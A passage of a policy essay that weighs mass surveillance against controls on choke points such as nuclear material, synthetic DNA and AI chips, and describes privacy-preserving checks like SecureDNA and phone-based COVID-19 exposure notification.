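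Dan Coats, Clapper's successor, still supported renewing the expiring parts of the law in 2019. Bamzai and Nitze thought that this programme had not been worth the trouble, but that a well-designed one with fewer legal restrictions might succeed. That is possible, though the earlier programme allowed three hops and kept its own five-year archive, and the Board could not find a case where these advantages had mattered.

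### How investigators found terrorism suspects

The New America Foundation, a think tank in Washington, studied what had started the investigations that led to terrorism charges, rather than what the NSA's programmes had produced. It looked at 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology whom the United States had charged since September 2001. Its researchers traced the origin of each case through court records and news coverage, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little* (2014).

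According to IBTimes UK, NSA surveillance accounted for 7.5 per cent of the methods that detected suspects, while informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations accounted for most of the rest. The 7.5 per cent includes both targeted and bulk NSA surveillance. The researchers also questioned whether the surveillance speeds up investigations. Common Dreams (2014) reports their finding that the FBI waited two months to wiretap Moalin after the NSA linked him to a phone number in Somalia.

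A critique in Lawfare, another national security website, called the study "fatally flawed", and the method has clear weaknesses. Court records and newspapers leave out help from classified sources, and the sample excludes plots abroad and plots that officials disrupted without charging anyone. A programme that supplied an important detail halfway through an investigation would not be counted as having started it. The study is still useful alongside the Board's review, because the Board saw classified material and reached a similar conclusion about telephone records.

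By the time the successor programme was in trouble, terrorists who used mobile phones were communicating over the internet instead of making ordinary calls (Landau and Lubin, 2020). Section 215 therefore lost value, and Section 702 became pivotal in tracking and preventing plots. Both sections allow surveillance without a suspect's knowledge, but under Section 702 the government begins with a foreign target outside the United States and reads what that person writes.

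### Watching actions instead of predicting intentions

Supporters of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon can fairly reply that the telephone programme used thin evidence, because a list of calls reveals little about what the callers are doing. AI software that monitors everyone's hands could detect when someone starts building a bomb, instead of having to predict who might. Far fewer innocent people assemble bombs than call suspicious numbers, so the false-positive rate could be much lower.

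AI also greatly reduces the shortage of analysts, and software can gather more evidence before passing a doubtful case to a person. A mistake might subject an innocent person to a short conversation with an officer, whereas a prediction from records might put them on a watchlist for years.

To test this reply, suppose software checks each of 300 million people once a minute for 16 waking hours a day, and one check in a million raises a false alarm. It would make 288 billion checks and raise 288,000 false alarms a day. If an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the country would need 3,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. That is a small force for such a large country, and the average person would hear from an officer only about once every three years.

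But the officers would hardly ever see a real attack. If each of the 300 plotters triggered one alarm in a year, about one alarm in 350,000 would be real, and an officer working normal hours would see a real one about every 16 years. The officer could very easily dismiss it as another mistake. Chemists, farmers and laboratory technicians would set off more than their share of the false alarms, and officers would get used to clearing them.

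### What the software could still miss

People with permission to handle dangerous materials, like the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, are the hardest to catch through mass surveillance. Software might flag a scientist who worked late or grew more bacteria than a project needed, but only if it had information about what the project needed. Colleagues could judge that better.

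Other preparation looks harmless because it is harmless until the last step. Growing yeast and growing a dangerous microbe involve many of the same movements, and a camera cannot show which organism is in the flask. An attacker could also divide the work among several people who do not know its purpose, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Somebody with a complete record of their actions might recognise the pattern, but surveillance software would have to connect the right few people among millions, and innocent colleagues divide work in the same way.

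Attackers will also try to avoid detection. A witness told a 2019 hearing on the telephone programme that terrorists know to stay off their phones. A tag that people must wear is harder to avoid than a phone, since taking it off would raise an alarm. But an attacker could block its view, work where the sensors are poor, or perform innocent versions of each step to learn which ones prompt a call from an officer. Engineers could fix each weakness once they found it, but with a sufficiently destructive weapon they might find it too late.

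More computing power helps least with the lack of examples. Engineers can measure false alarms accurately because innocent people are plentiful, but to measure missed attacks they need attacks, and mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons are extremely rare. A system would have to detect 299 attacks without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent of them. For a weapon that could kill billions, Bostrom's assumptions require no more than one miss in 800,000. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 2.4 million detections without a miss.

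Staged attacks can provide some of these examples, and AI could help invent more. They would test the software well against methods the testers had thought of. But a black ball would be a new technology, so nobody would know before its discovery what preparing to use it looked like. The software could instead flag anything unusual, but most unusual behaviour is innocent.

Automated detection could still work. AI might become good enough to understand the purpose of most things people do, and even a mediocre system might stop many attackers if their weapon takes months of distinctive work to make. But a government could not know that its system was almost perfect until attackers had tested it.

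### When targeted monitoring does better

Targeted monitoring raises the share of alarms that are real by starting with people who are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose tips, informants and earlier investigations produce a list of 30,000 people that includes 30 of the country's 300 plotters. The detection system from the first example would flag about 30 plotters and 30 innocent people on the list. Half the alarms would be real, instead of one in a thousand, with no improvement in the technology. Investigators would have time to spend weeks on each alarm.

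But the other 270 plotters are not on the list. Targeted monitoring depends on a lead connecting a plotter to a known danger, such as a recruiter, a worried relative or a previous crime. Zazi came to the government's attention because he did not know how to mix the explosives and had to ask. Organised groups such as Aum produce many such leads, but a person who already has the skill and tells nobody may produce none.

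Mass monitoring does better in only a few situations. One is after an attack, when a full archive can help police trace accomplices whom nobody suspected at the time. The American telephone archive went back five years, whereas companies had to keep call records for only 18 months. Another is before an attack, when the attacker leaves no lead but the preparation meets Bostrom's three conditions: it is slow, visible and distinctive. If the preparation does not meet those conditions, mass monitoring will probably miss the attacker too.

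Where attackers need a rare ingredient or machine, the government can monitor the supply instead of guessing which of 300 million people is dangerous, because the few people capable of an attack must first get it from someone.

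## Controlling materials and machines instead of people

A choke point is a scarce material, machine or supplier that a dangerous project cannot do without. To control one, a government has to know who sells the item, who buys it and where it ends up. Wrongly flagging a customer delays a delivery by a few days, which is less harmful than the job loss or prison sentence that can follow when mass surveillance flags an innocent person.

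### Five conditions

Supply controls can replace surveillance of people only for certain items. The dangerous project must need the item and have no easy substitute for it, or attackers will get around the controls. The item must be scarce, since nobody can control common goods such as glass or batteries. Inspectors must be able to detect it or the plants that make it. It should also come from few suppliers, so that a government can check all of them.

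Few items meet all five conditions, and the three that governments have tried hardest to control meet them unequally.

| Condition | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Synthetic DNA | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, for any nuclear weapon | For building a virus from its sequence, but not for growing a natural strain | For training the strongest models, much less for running them |
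| Scarce | Yes | No, laboratories order it every day | Partly, since factories make millions a year |
| Detectable | Yes, from radiation and large plants | Only if somebody reads the sequence | Large data centres are, single chips are not |
| Few suppliers | Yes, mostly states | No, there are many companies in many countries | Yes, a few designers and fewer advanced factories |
| Hard to replace | Yes | Less so as desktop machines improve | For now |

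### Nuclear material

Unlike Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb, a real nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom adds that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. He partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Those efforts were easier because the material is so hard to make.

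The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has accepted its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The method resembles a bank audit:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of every delivery and shipment.
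2. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories.
3. Between visits, seals show whether anybody has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they found and ask the state to explain any gap.

Inspectors calculate the gap as

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

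A gap does not prove theft, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go into a weapon with little further work, inspectors aim to detect a loss of that size within about a month.

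Accounting works well for fuel rods, which people can count, but badly for liquids and powders. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen anything. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent checks.

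In 1992 inspectors used this system to catch North Korea in a false declaration. The government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant, and laboratories found traces showing that workers had separated plutonium several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two sites where they suspected it had hidden waste, and in 1993 the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council. Although inspectors had detected the violation, other governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

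In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. They had been checking the material Iraq declared and had little practical means of looking for the rest. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples at undeclared sites, though states can choose whether to sign it.

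The whole system needs only a few hundred inspectors to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. They intrude on governments and power companies but hardly on private life. Pervasive police surveillance in North Korea and Iraq did nothing to expose what the state itself was doing, as was also the case at Sverdlovsk.

### Synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers sell to ordinary researchers at low prices, so a government cannot ration DNA as it does plutonium. It can only have someone check each order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a customer who copies the published sequence of a smallpox protein and sends it to a synthesis company. AI can help design such a sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule.

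A company that screens its orders first checks whether the customer works for a real institution and has a plausible use for the DNA. Software then compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so good software also translates the ordered DNA into protein sequences and compares those. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order and may question the customer. The company then ships the DNA, delays it or refuses the order.

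The checks have been easy to get past. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Buyers can easily evade the checks by splitting an order between companies, because each company sees only its own piece.

AI poses a more difficult problem for screening software, which looks for sequences that resemble known threats. A protein's effect depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can change much of the sequence while trying to keep the shape. In a Microsoft-led study published in Science in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used freely available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins. They ran the matching genes through four screening programs, which failed to detect many of them reliably.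 The researchers told the developers before publishing. After the developers wrote patches, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work.

The test took place entirely on computers and nobody made the redesigned toxins, so it does not show how many would have poisoned anyone. But it suggests that defenders can repair a screening system quickly when friendly researchers find the flaw first. An attacker would have no reason to report a flaw, and even the patched software missed some of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

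American regulators have moved in the same direction. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that on 13 October 2026 a federal standard for DNA screening would switch from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised companies. Judging function is much harder than matching sequences against a list, because nobody knows what many sequences do.

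In late 2026, no general American law required DNA companies to screen their orders. The Trump administration withdrew the previous government's framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one. The replacement covers federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress must cover other buyers. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would force the government to act on screening, and the House has a narrower bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for screening to be required by law.

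Industries seldom want to be regulated, but companies that already screen nucleic acid orders have a reason to support mandatory screening, because they pay for it while their competitors do not. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the reasons for the policy's political momentum. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

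Other governments are at a similar stage. Britain is considering a law that would require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate and report suspicious requests to the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One country's law has limited effect when customers can order from abroad, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34 per cent. Hopkins thinks America could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of any company that sells to American customers. This would give a reason to screen only to foreign companies that want to sell in America.

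Even an ambitious plan leaves gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are careless.

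Suppose 80 per cent of DNA suppliers screen orders, and 90 per cent of those recognise a particular dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random would stop it 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who tried three suppliers independently would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting the DNA from at least one. But the first supplier he tries also has a 72 per cent chance of noticing the order, and if it tells the police, he may never place a second one. Screening therefore protects far better when companies report suspicious orders, which requires somebody to keep records about customers. Cryptographic screening could reduce what the checkers learn about other customers' designs.

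### AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, usually in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of the chips, very few factories can make them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines those factories need. A government can therefore control the supply at several stages.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Exporters need a licence, and the government can refuse it or limit what they may send. But chips are small and valuable, and a buyer in a third country can resell them. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In an indictment four months earlier, prosecutors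 alleged another route through Thailand and Malaysia. American authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and says it complied with the law.

These are accusations, and they do not show what share of exported chips is diverted. Nvidia has called the diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Nobody outside the smuggling networks can verify that, because the known cases include only the smugglers investigators noticed.

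A Chinese company could also get the same computing power without smuggling, by renting chips in a data centre abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American export officials had advised that providing computing as a service was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, changed this with a new rule in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

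The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide computing above a set limit to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sellers now need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

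To follow the rule, exporters must learn about their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects them to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who its clients are and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The control can also apply years after the sale, if the data centre starts serving a restricted client. The United States has less information about its own industry in one respect, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that made American developers report their largest training runs and computing clusters.

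### Finding a chip after the sale

The proposed Chip Security Act would combat smuggling by requiring sellers to show where exported chips are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods. An inspector could count the chips at the buyer's site, or an American company that controls them could certify that none is missing. A third method is a location check over the internet, which journalists at MIT Technology Review consider the hardest to evade.

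In such a check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The method can distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but not show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. The weak point is the secret key that signs the reply. If smugglers can copy it from the chip, an ordinary computer in the approved country can answer instead.

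Whether the method works at scale has been disputed. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas data centres to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That makes it hard to maintain that tracking is technically impossible. It is weaker evidence that the software would catch a smuggler who tries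 to deceive it, since most of those processors presumably belong to customers with nothing to hide.

Critics also worry about security. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that a location check would give hackers a new way into the systems the chips run. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). This addresses the worst fear, but a location check could still create vulnerabilities because any software that communicates with an outside server can contain mistakes.

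The bill would therefore help officials find a diverted chip but not turn it off. Foster plans to propose a stronger control in 2027. Operators of advanced processors would need a licence, which each processor would have to verify before going online. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would also give whoever issued the licences, or stole the means to issue them, the power to shut down data centres in other countries.

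The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The package also includes a measure against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which would slow China's attempts to replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

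### When the same model gets cheaper

A choke point weakens when people need less of the controlled item or learn to make it themselves. Uranium enrichment became easier to hide when centrifuges replaced the enormous plants of the 1940s, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Controls on enrichment took decades to weaken, but in AI the number of chips needed for a given ability falls every year, as researchers find more efficient training methods and chips get better.

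Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, and the cost of reaching the same level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is

cost = $100 million / r^t

At first, only a large company can afford the project. If r is 3, the same ability costs about $1.2 million after four years, which a small firm could afford. If r is 6, it costs about $77,000, which a well-off person could afford.

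The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods alone halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Their 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, meaning that the computing needed fell by a factor of between about 5.3 and 1.8 each year. Even at the slow end, the cost of the $100 million run would fall to about $9 million after four years, before counting cheaper hardware. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. And the calculation leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which could cost a newcomer more than the successful run.

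If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million pays for about 23,000 chips for 90 days. Four years later, if the whole saving comes from better methods, the same result takes about 290 chips at the slower of the two rates and 18 at the faster. The run would fall below 760 chips, the equivalent of the new American limit, after about three years at the slower rate and two at the faster. A government that leaves its limit unchanged then no longer controls that ability. If it lowers the limit to keep up, it has to inspect universities, small companies and eventually private offices.

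The ability can also spread without new training runs. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, which anyone with enough hardware, often a single server, can download and run. No government can recall the copies. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies with the test. The November chip rule also formally removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights, though a licence requirement would have been hard to enforce against a file that people were already sharing.

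Some capabilities may take longer than four months to spread, because a developer may keep its most dangerous model private and the gap in one subject, such as biology, may be wider than a general score shows. But if someone publishes an equally capable model within months, restrictions on training give very little protection against small groups. Chip controls might still delay that publication if they keep the developer from training the model. This matters particularly for China, where developers publish more of their models, as ChinaTalk notes.

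### DNA printers on the bench

Benchtop synthesizers weaken the control of DNA because users can print it in their own laboratories without placing an order that someone else could check. Most of these machines make short strands, which the user then has to join together, and the laboratory trial with novices showed how much skill such work takes. Better machines will probably remove some of that difficulty.

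Manufacturers of benchtop devices could sell only to customers they have checked, and build machines that screen every sequence before printing it. Monrad and colleagues include these manufacturers in their 80 per cent target. But while a supplier can update its own screening software quickly, a machine in a private laboratory may run old software for years, and its owner can take it apart. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by building machines that print only with a current connection. Bostrom's proposal to leave synthesis to a few closely monitored companies would avoid the problem, but legitimate researchers would have to wait for deliveries.

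The machines also need special chemicals and cartridges, which regulators could monitor if the machines themselves became common. That might preserve a choke point for longer, but only until somebody sold a machine that worked with ordinary supplies.

### Is buying time enough?

Defenders of choke points usually argue that they delay the spread of weapons. A five-year delay in which few people can make a weapon is valuable because governments can use it to prepare defences. Choke points also restrict freedom very little and don't create a surveillance state. An exporter who has to check who owns a data centre has more paperwork, and a biologist who has to explain an order loses some time.

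The objection is that the time will run out, and the state will then have to monitor far more people or give up control. The history of the chip rules partly supports this objection. Officials started with shipments to China, then found that chips were reaching China through other countries, and then that companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. After each discovery, officials extended the rules to more businesses. So far the rules cover only businesses, most of them large. But by the calculation above, a government determined to stop anyone from repeating a $100 million training run would have to track far smaller groups of chips within four years.

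The problem is more serious for those who want to stop AI development altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes building the means for an international halt, partly through controls on specialised chips. The halt might have to last until decades of research had made AI safe. If training costs fell by a factor of 3 a year, the $100 million run would cost about $1,700 after ten years. A halt would probably slow this fall, but only if it also restricted research into better methods, and monitoring researchers is much more intrusive than counting chips. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that large AI projects are easy to detect today because they need many thousands of chips, and that they could become harder to detect.

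The objection is weaker where the physical item remains necessary. A better chatbot cannot replace the equipment needed to enrich uranium, and nuclear controls have lasted for decades even though the basic physics is public. Synthetic DNA falls between uranium and chips. If screening covered nearly all suppliers and machines, a government could lose control of AI models and still make it hard to build a virus, because a single difficult step can stop an attack. Screening would not help against somebody who already had a dangerous natural strain. In a cyberattack, an attacker who has the model and a computer usually needs no other material that a government could control.

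When a choke point erodes, a third option is for states to stop controlling the old capability and guard only newer ones. This is reckless unless defences have made the old capability less dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software may be nearly harmless once people have fixed those flaws, but instructions for a contagious germ could remain dangerous for decades. If nobody develops a defence against such a germ, governments will have good reason to check thousands of small laboratories and their equipment. How much these checks restrict freedom will depend on what they reveal about the people doing legitimate work there.

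## Monitoring that reveals only the forbidden act

An inspector who searches a laboratory for one forbidden virus also sees whatever else the scientists there are working on. A bomb-sniffing dog that checks every bag at an airport intrudes much less, because its handler learns whether a bag contains explosives but nothing about the owner's letters or medicines. If governments could monitor dangerous work this way, they could check everyone while learning very little about each person, and close monitoring would be less likely to become oppressive.

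*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the dog as an example of structured transparency. The paper defines a system as having this property to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it.

Everyday checks often reveal more than they need to. A barman who checks a customer's age on a driving licence also sees the name and address. Anyone who receives information can also copy it and use it for something else. A government can appoint a supervisor to prevent this, but the supervisor then sees the information too and also needs supervision.

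Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts:

- *Input privacy* lets someone process information without seeing it, as a postal worker delivers a sealed letter.
- *Output privacy* stops people from working backwards from a result to the information behind it. If an office of two people publishes its average salary, each can work out what the other earns, whereas an average for ten thousand people reveals almost nothing about any of them.
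- *Input verification* shows that the information comes from a trustworthy source. A digital licence could prove to the barman that the government has confirmed the customer's age, without showing him anything else.
- *Output verification* shows that somebody processed the information correctly, as when a tax auditor checks a company's calculations.
- *Flow governance* settles who can change the rules. If a safe-deposit box opens only with two keys, neither keyholder can open it alone.

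A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A sealed envelope can hide a letter bomb, so input privacy doesn't help security without some form of verification. Verification usually reduces privacy, because the person checking has to see the contents. Cryptography can sometimes avoid this by letting a computer calculate with data it cannot read. In 2020, Trask and colleagues thought these tools still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. But specialised systems exist, including one that checks DNA orders.

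### Checking a DNA order without reading it

When a supplier screens a DNA order, both the order and the list of dangerous sequences may need to be secret, since the order can contain a company's unpublished research and the list could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, tries to protect both. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

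1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces of 30 or 42 DNA letters. It also translates the order into protein and cuts that into pieces of 20 amino acids.
2. It converts each piece into a number and disguises, or "blinds", the number with a random value that it keeps to itself.
3. It sends the blinded number to several key servers. Each server applies its own share of a secret key and returns the result.
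4. The supplier's software combines the replies and removes the random value. This leaves a fingerprint of the piece that nobody can compute without the key servers' help.
5. It sends the fingerprints to a database of fingerprints of dangerous sequences, all made with the same key. The database looks for exact matches and replies that the order is accepted, needs attention or is denied.

The method works because the supplier can remove its random value after the servers have applied the key. If M is the number for a piece of DNA, b the random value and k the key, then

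((M^b)^k)^(1/b) = M^k

A toy version uses only the remainders left after dividing by 23. Suppose the piece becomes the number 4, the random value is 3 and the key is 5. The supplier calculates 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends 18 to the key servers. They raise 18 to the fifth power and return the remainder, 3. In this arithmetic, raising a number to the fourth power undoes raising it to the third, so the supplier calculates 3^4 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. Raising 4 directly to the fifth power also gives 12, so if the same piece is on the hazard list, the database will contain 12. The key servers have seen only 18, which could have come from almost any piece. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody could reverse the calculation by trial and error.

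Without a secret key, the database operator could make fingerprints of every likely sequence and see which ones matched a customer's order. The supplier could discover the hazard list in the same way. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many fingerprints anyone can request. Each server holds only a share of the key. If there are five servers and the system needs three, the shares from any two reveal nothing about the key. The servers also change their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between changes.

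The supplier still reads the order, since it has to make the DNA, but the customer gains privacy from the screening service. The supplier learns whether the order contains a listed sequence and, if the hazard is publicly known, which one. The database operator learns the order's length and may be able to tell that two customers have ordered the same piece. If a piece matches, the operator also learns which entry it matched. A benchtop machine could run the same check before printing, so no outside company would need to see the order.

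The developers tested the system on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It found no match in 96 per cent of them and would have denied about 0.4 per cent. Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms, because every denied sequence came from something closely related to a listed hazard. If the sequences were independent, zero random false alarms in 150,000 would still be compatible with a true rate of one in 50,000.

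An exact match does not show that a customer is a criminal. The suppliers had presumably made the denied sequences for legitimate customers, such as laboratories working on vaccines. Baum and colleagues expect fewer than 100 first-time denials a day worldwide, and nearly all would probably involve legitimate scientists. The system therefore lets a laboratory's biosafety officer issue a digital permit for particular pathogens, which the laboratory attaches to its orders. A fingerprint cannot show whether the scientists' purpose is legitimate, so somebody who knows them decides.

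### What SecureDNA users still have to trust

Cryptography cannot make a supplier run the check, so a dishonest company can skip it unless the synthesis machine itself won't work without approval. When a supplier does run the check, the database signs and dates a statement of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list. The supplier can use this statement to show that it followed the rules.

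Customers also have to trust the key servers' operators not to conspire, because enough of them together could use the key to work out secret sequences by guessing. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a weakness in how the system's computers confirm each other's identity, which a later version of the software fixed. They also point out that everything depends on the SecureDNA Foundation, which issues the certificates and releases the software. The foundation can therefore change the system by itself, even though the secret key is split among many operators.

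Someone also has to write the list of hazards, and Baum and colleagues say that, by design, nobody would know all of it. Scientists could add new threats without revealing them to the operators of the key servers or the database, or even to each other. In practice, the foundation's staff follow the scientific literature and update the list, and when the paper appeared every entry was a publicly known hazard. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, since public documents already describe most of the hazards. A public list would be easier to check for mistakes and abuse, so the case for secrecy is strongest for the few dangers not yet widely known.

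### Contact tracing on the phone

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used phones to find out who had been close to an infected person. This information is highly sensitive because a list of someone's contacts can reveal an affair, a journalist's source or membership of a banned group. Some countries warned people without collecting such lists.

Apple and Google built the best-known system for doing this. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to calculate an identifier for each ten-minute interval. The phone broadcasts its current identifier over Bluetooth, and nearby phones store it. Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* explains that the identifier changes about every 15 minutes so that nobody can track a phone by listening for the same signal all day.

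If the phone's owner tests positive and agrees to share the result, the phone uploads its keys for up to the last 14 days. Every other phone downloads the keys of all infected users, recalculates the 144 identifiers that each key produces, and checks whether it has received any of them. The matching happens on the phones, so the central server never gets a record of who met whom. Keys from people who never test positive stay on their phones.

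The protection has limits. After an infected person uploads a key, someone who had recorded Bluetooth signals around a city could link that person's signals, but only within a single day, because Google and Apple made the key change daily. In *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy*, Google also promised that only public health authorities would use the system, and only for COVID-19. No mathematical property of the identifiers guaranteed this, so the companies enforced it through their control of the software.

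England and Wales launched an app using this system in September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its first three months, when about 16.5 million people, 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings, and 6 per cent of the people who received one later tested positive.

"The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app" estimated the number of cases the app prevented in two ways. The first was a model that combined the number of warnings, the chance that a warned person was infected, how early the warning arrived and how well people kept to quarantine. Assuming that quarantine prevented 61 per cent of onward infections, the model put the number at 284,000, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. The second method compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar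 case rates before the launch. Places with more users had fewer cases afterwards, and the difference implied 594,000 cases prevented, with a 95 per cent interval from 317,000 to 914,000.

About 1.9 million cases occurred in this period, so by these estimates the app prevented between 13 and 24 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. The higher figure may be an overestimate if people in areas with many users were also more careful in other ways. The lower figure excludes any cases prevented because users kept their distance knowing the app was running. Wymant and colleagues thought the true number probably lay between the two. A later study, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that the app prevented about a million cases in its first year, with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million.

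This is good evidence that a system can do useful work without giving a government a record of everyone's contacts. It applies only partly to the search for attackers. Only about one in 17 people who received a warning later tested positive. That error rate was tolerable because infection was common enough to keep it from being worse, and a false alarm meant some days at home. The warnings also went to the people who needed them. A system for catching attackers has to alert somebody else, against the attacker's wishes, so a false alarm also takes some privacy from an innocent person.

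### Singapore and Henan

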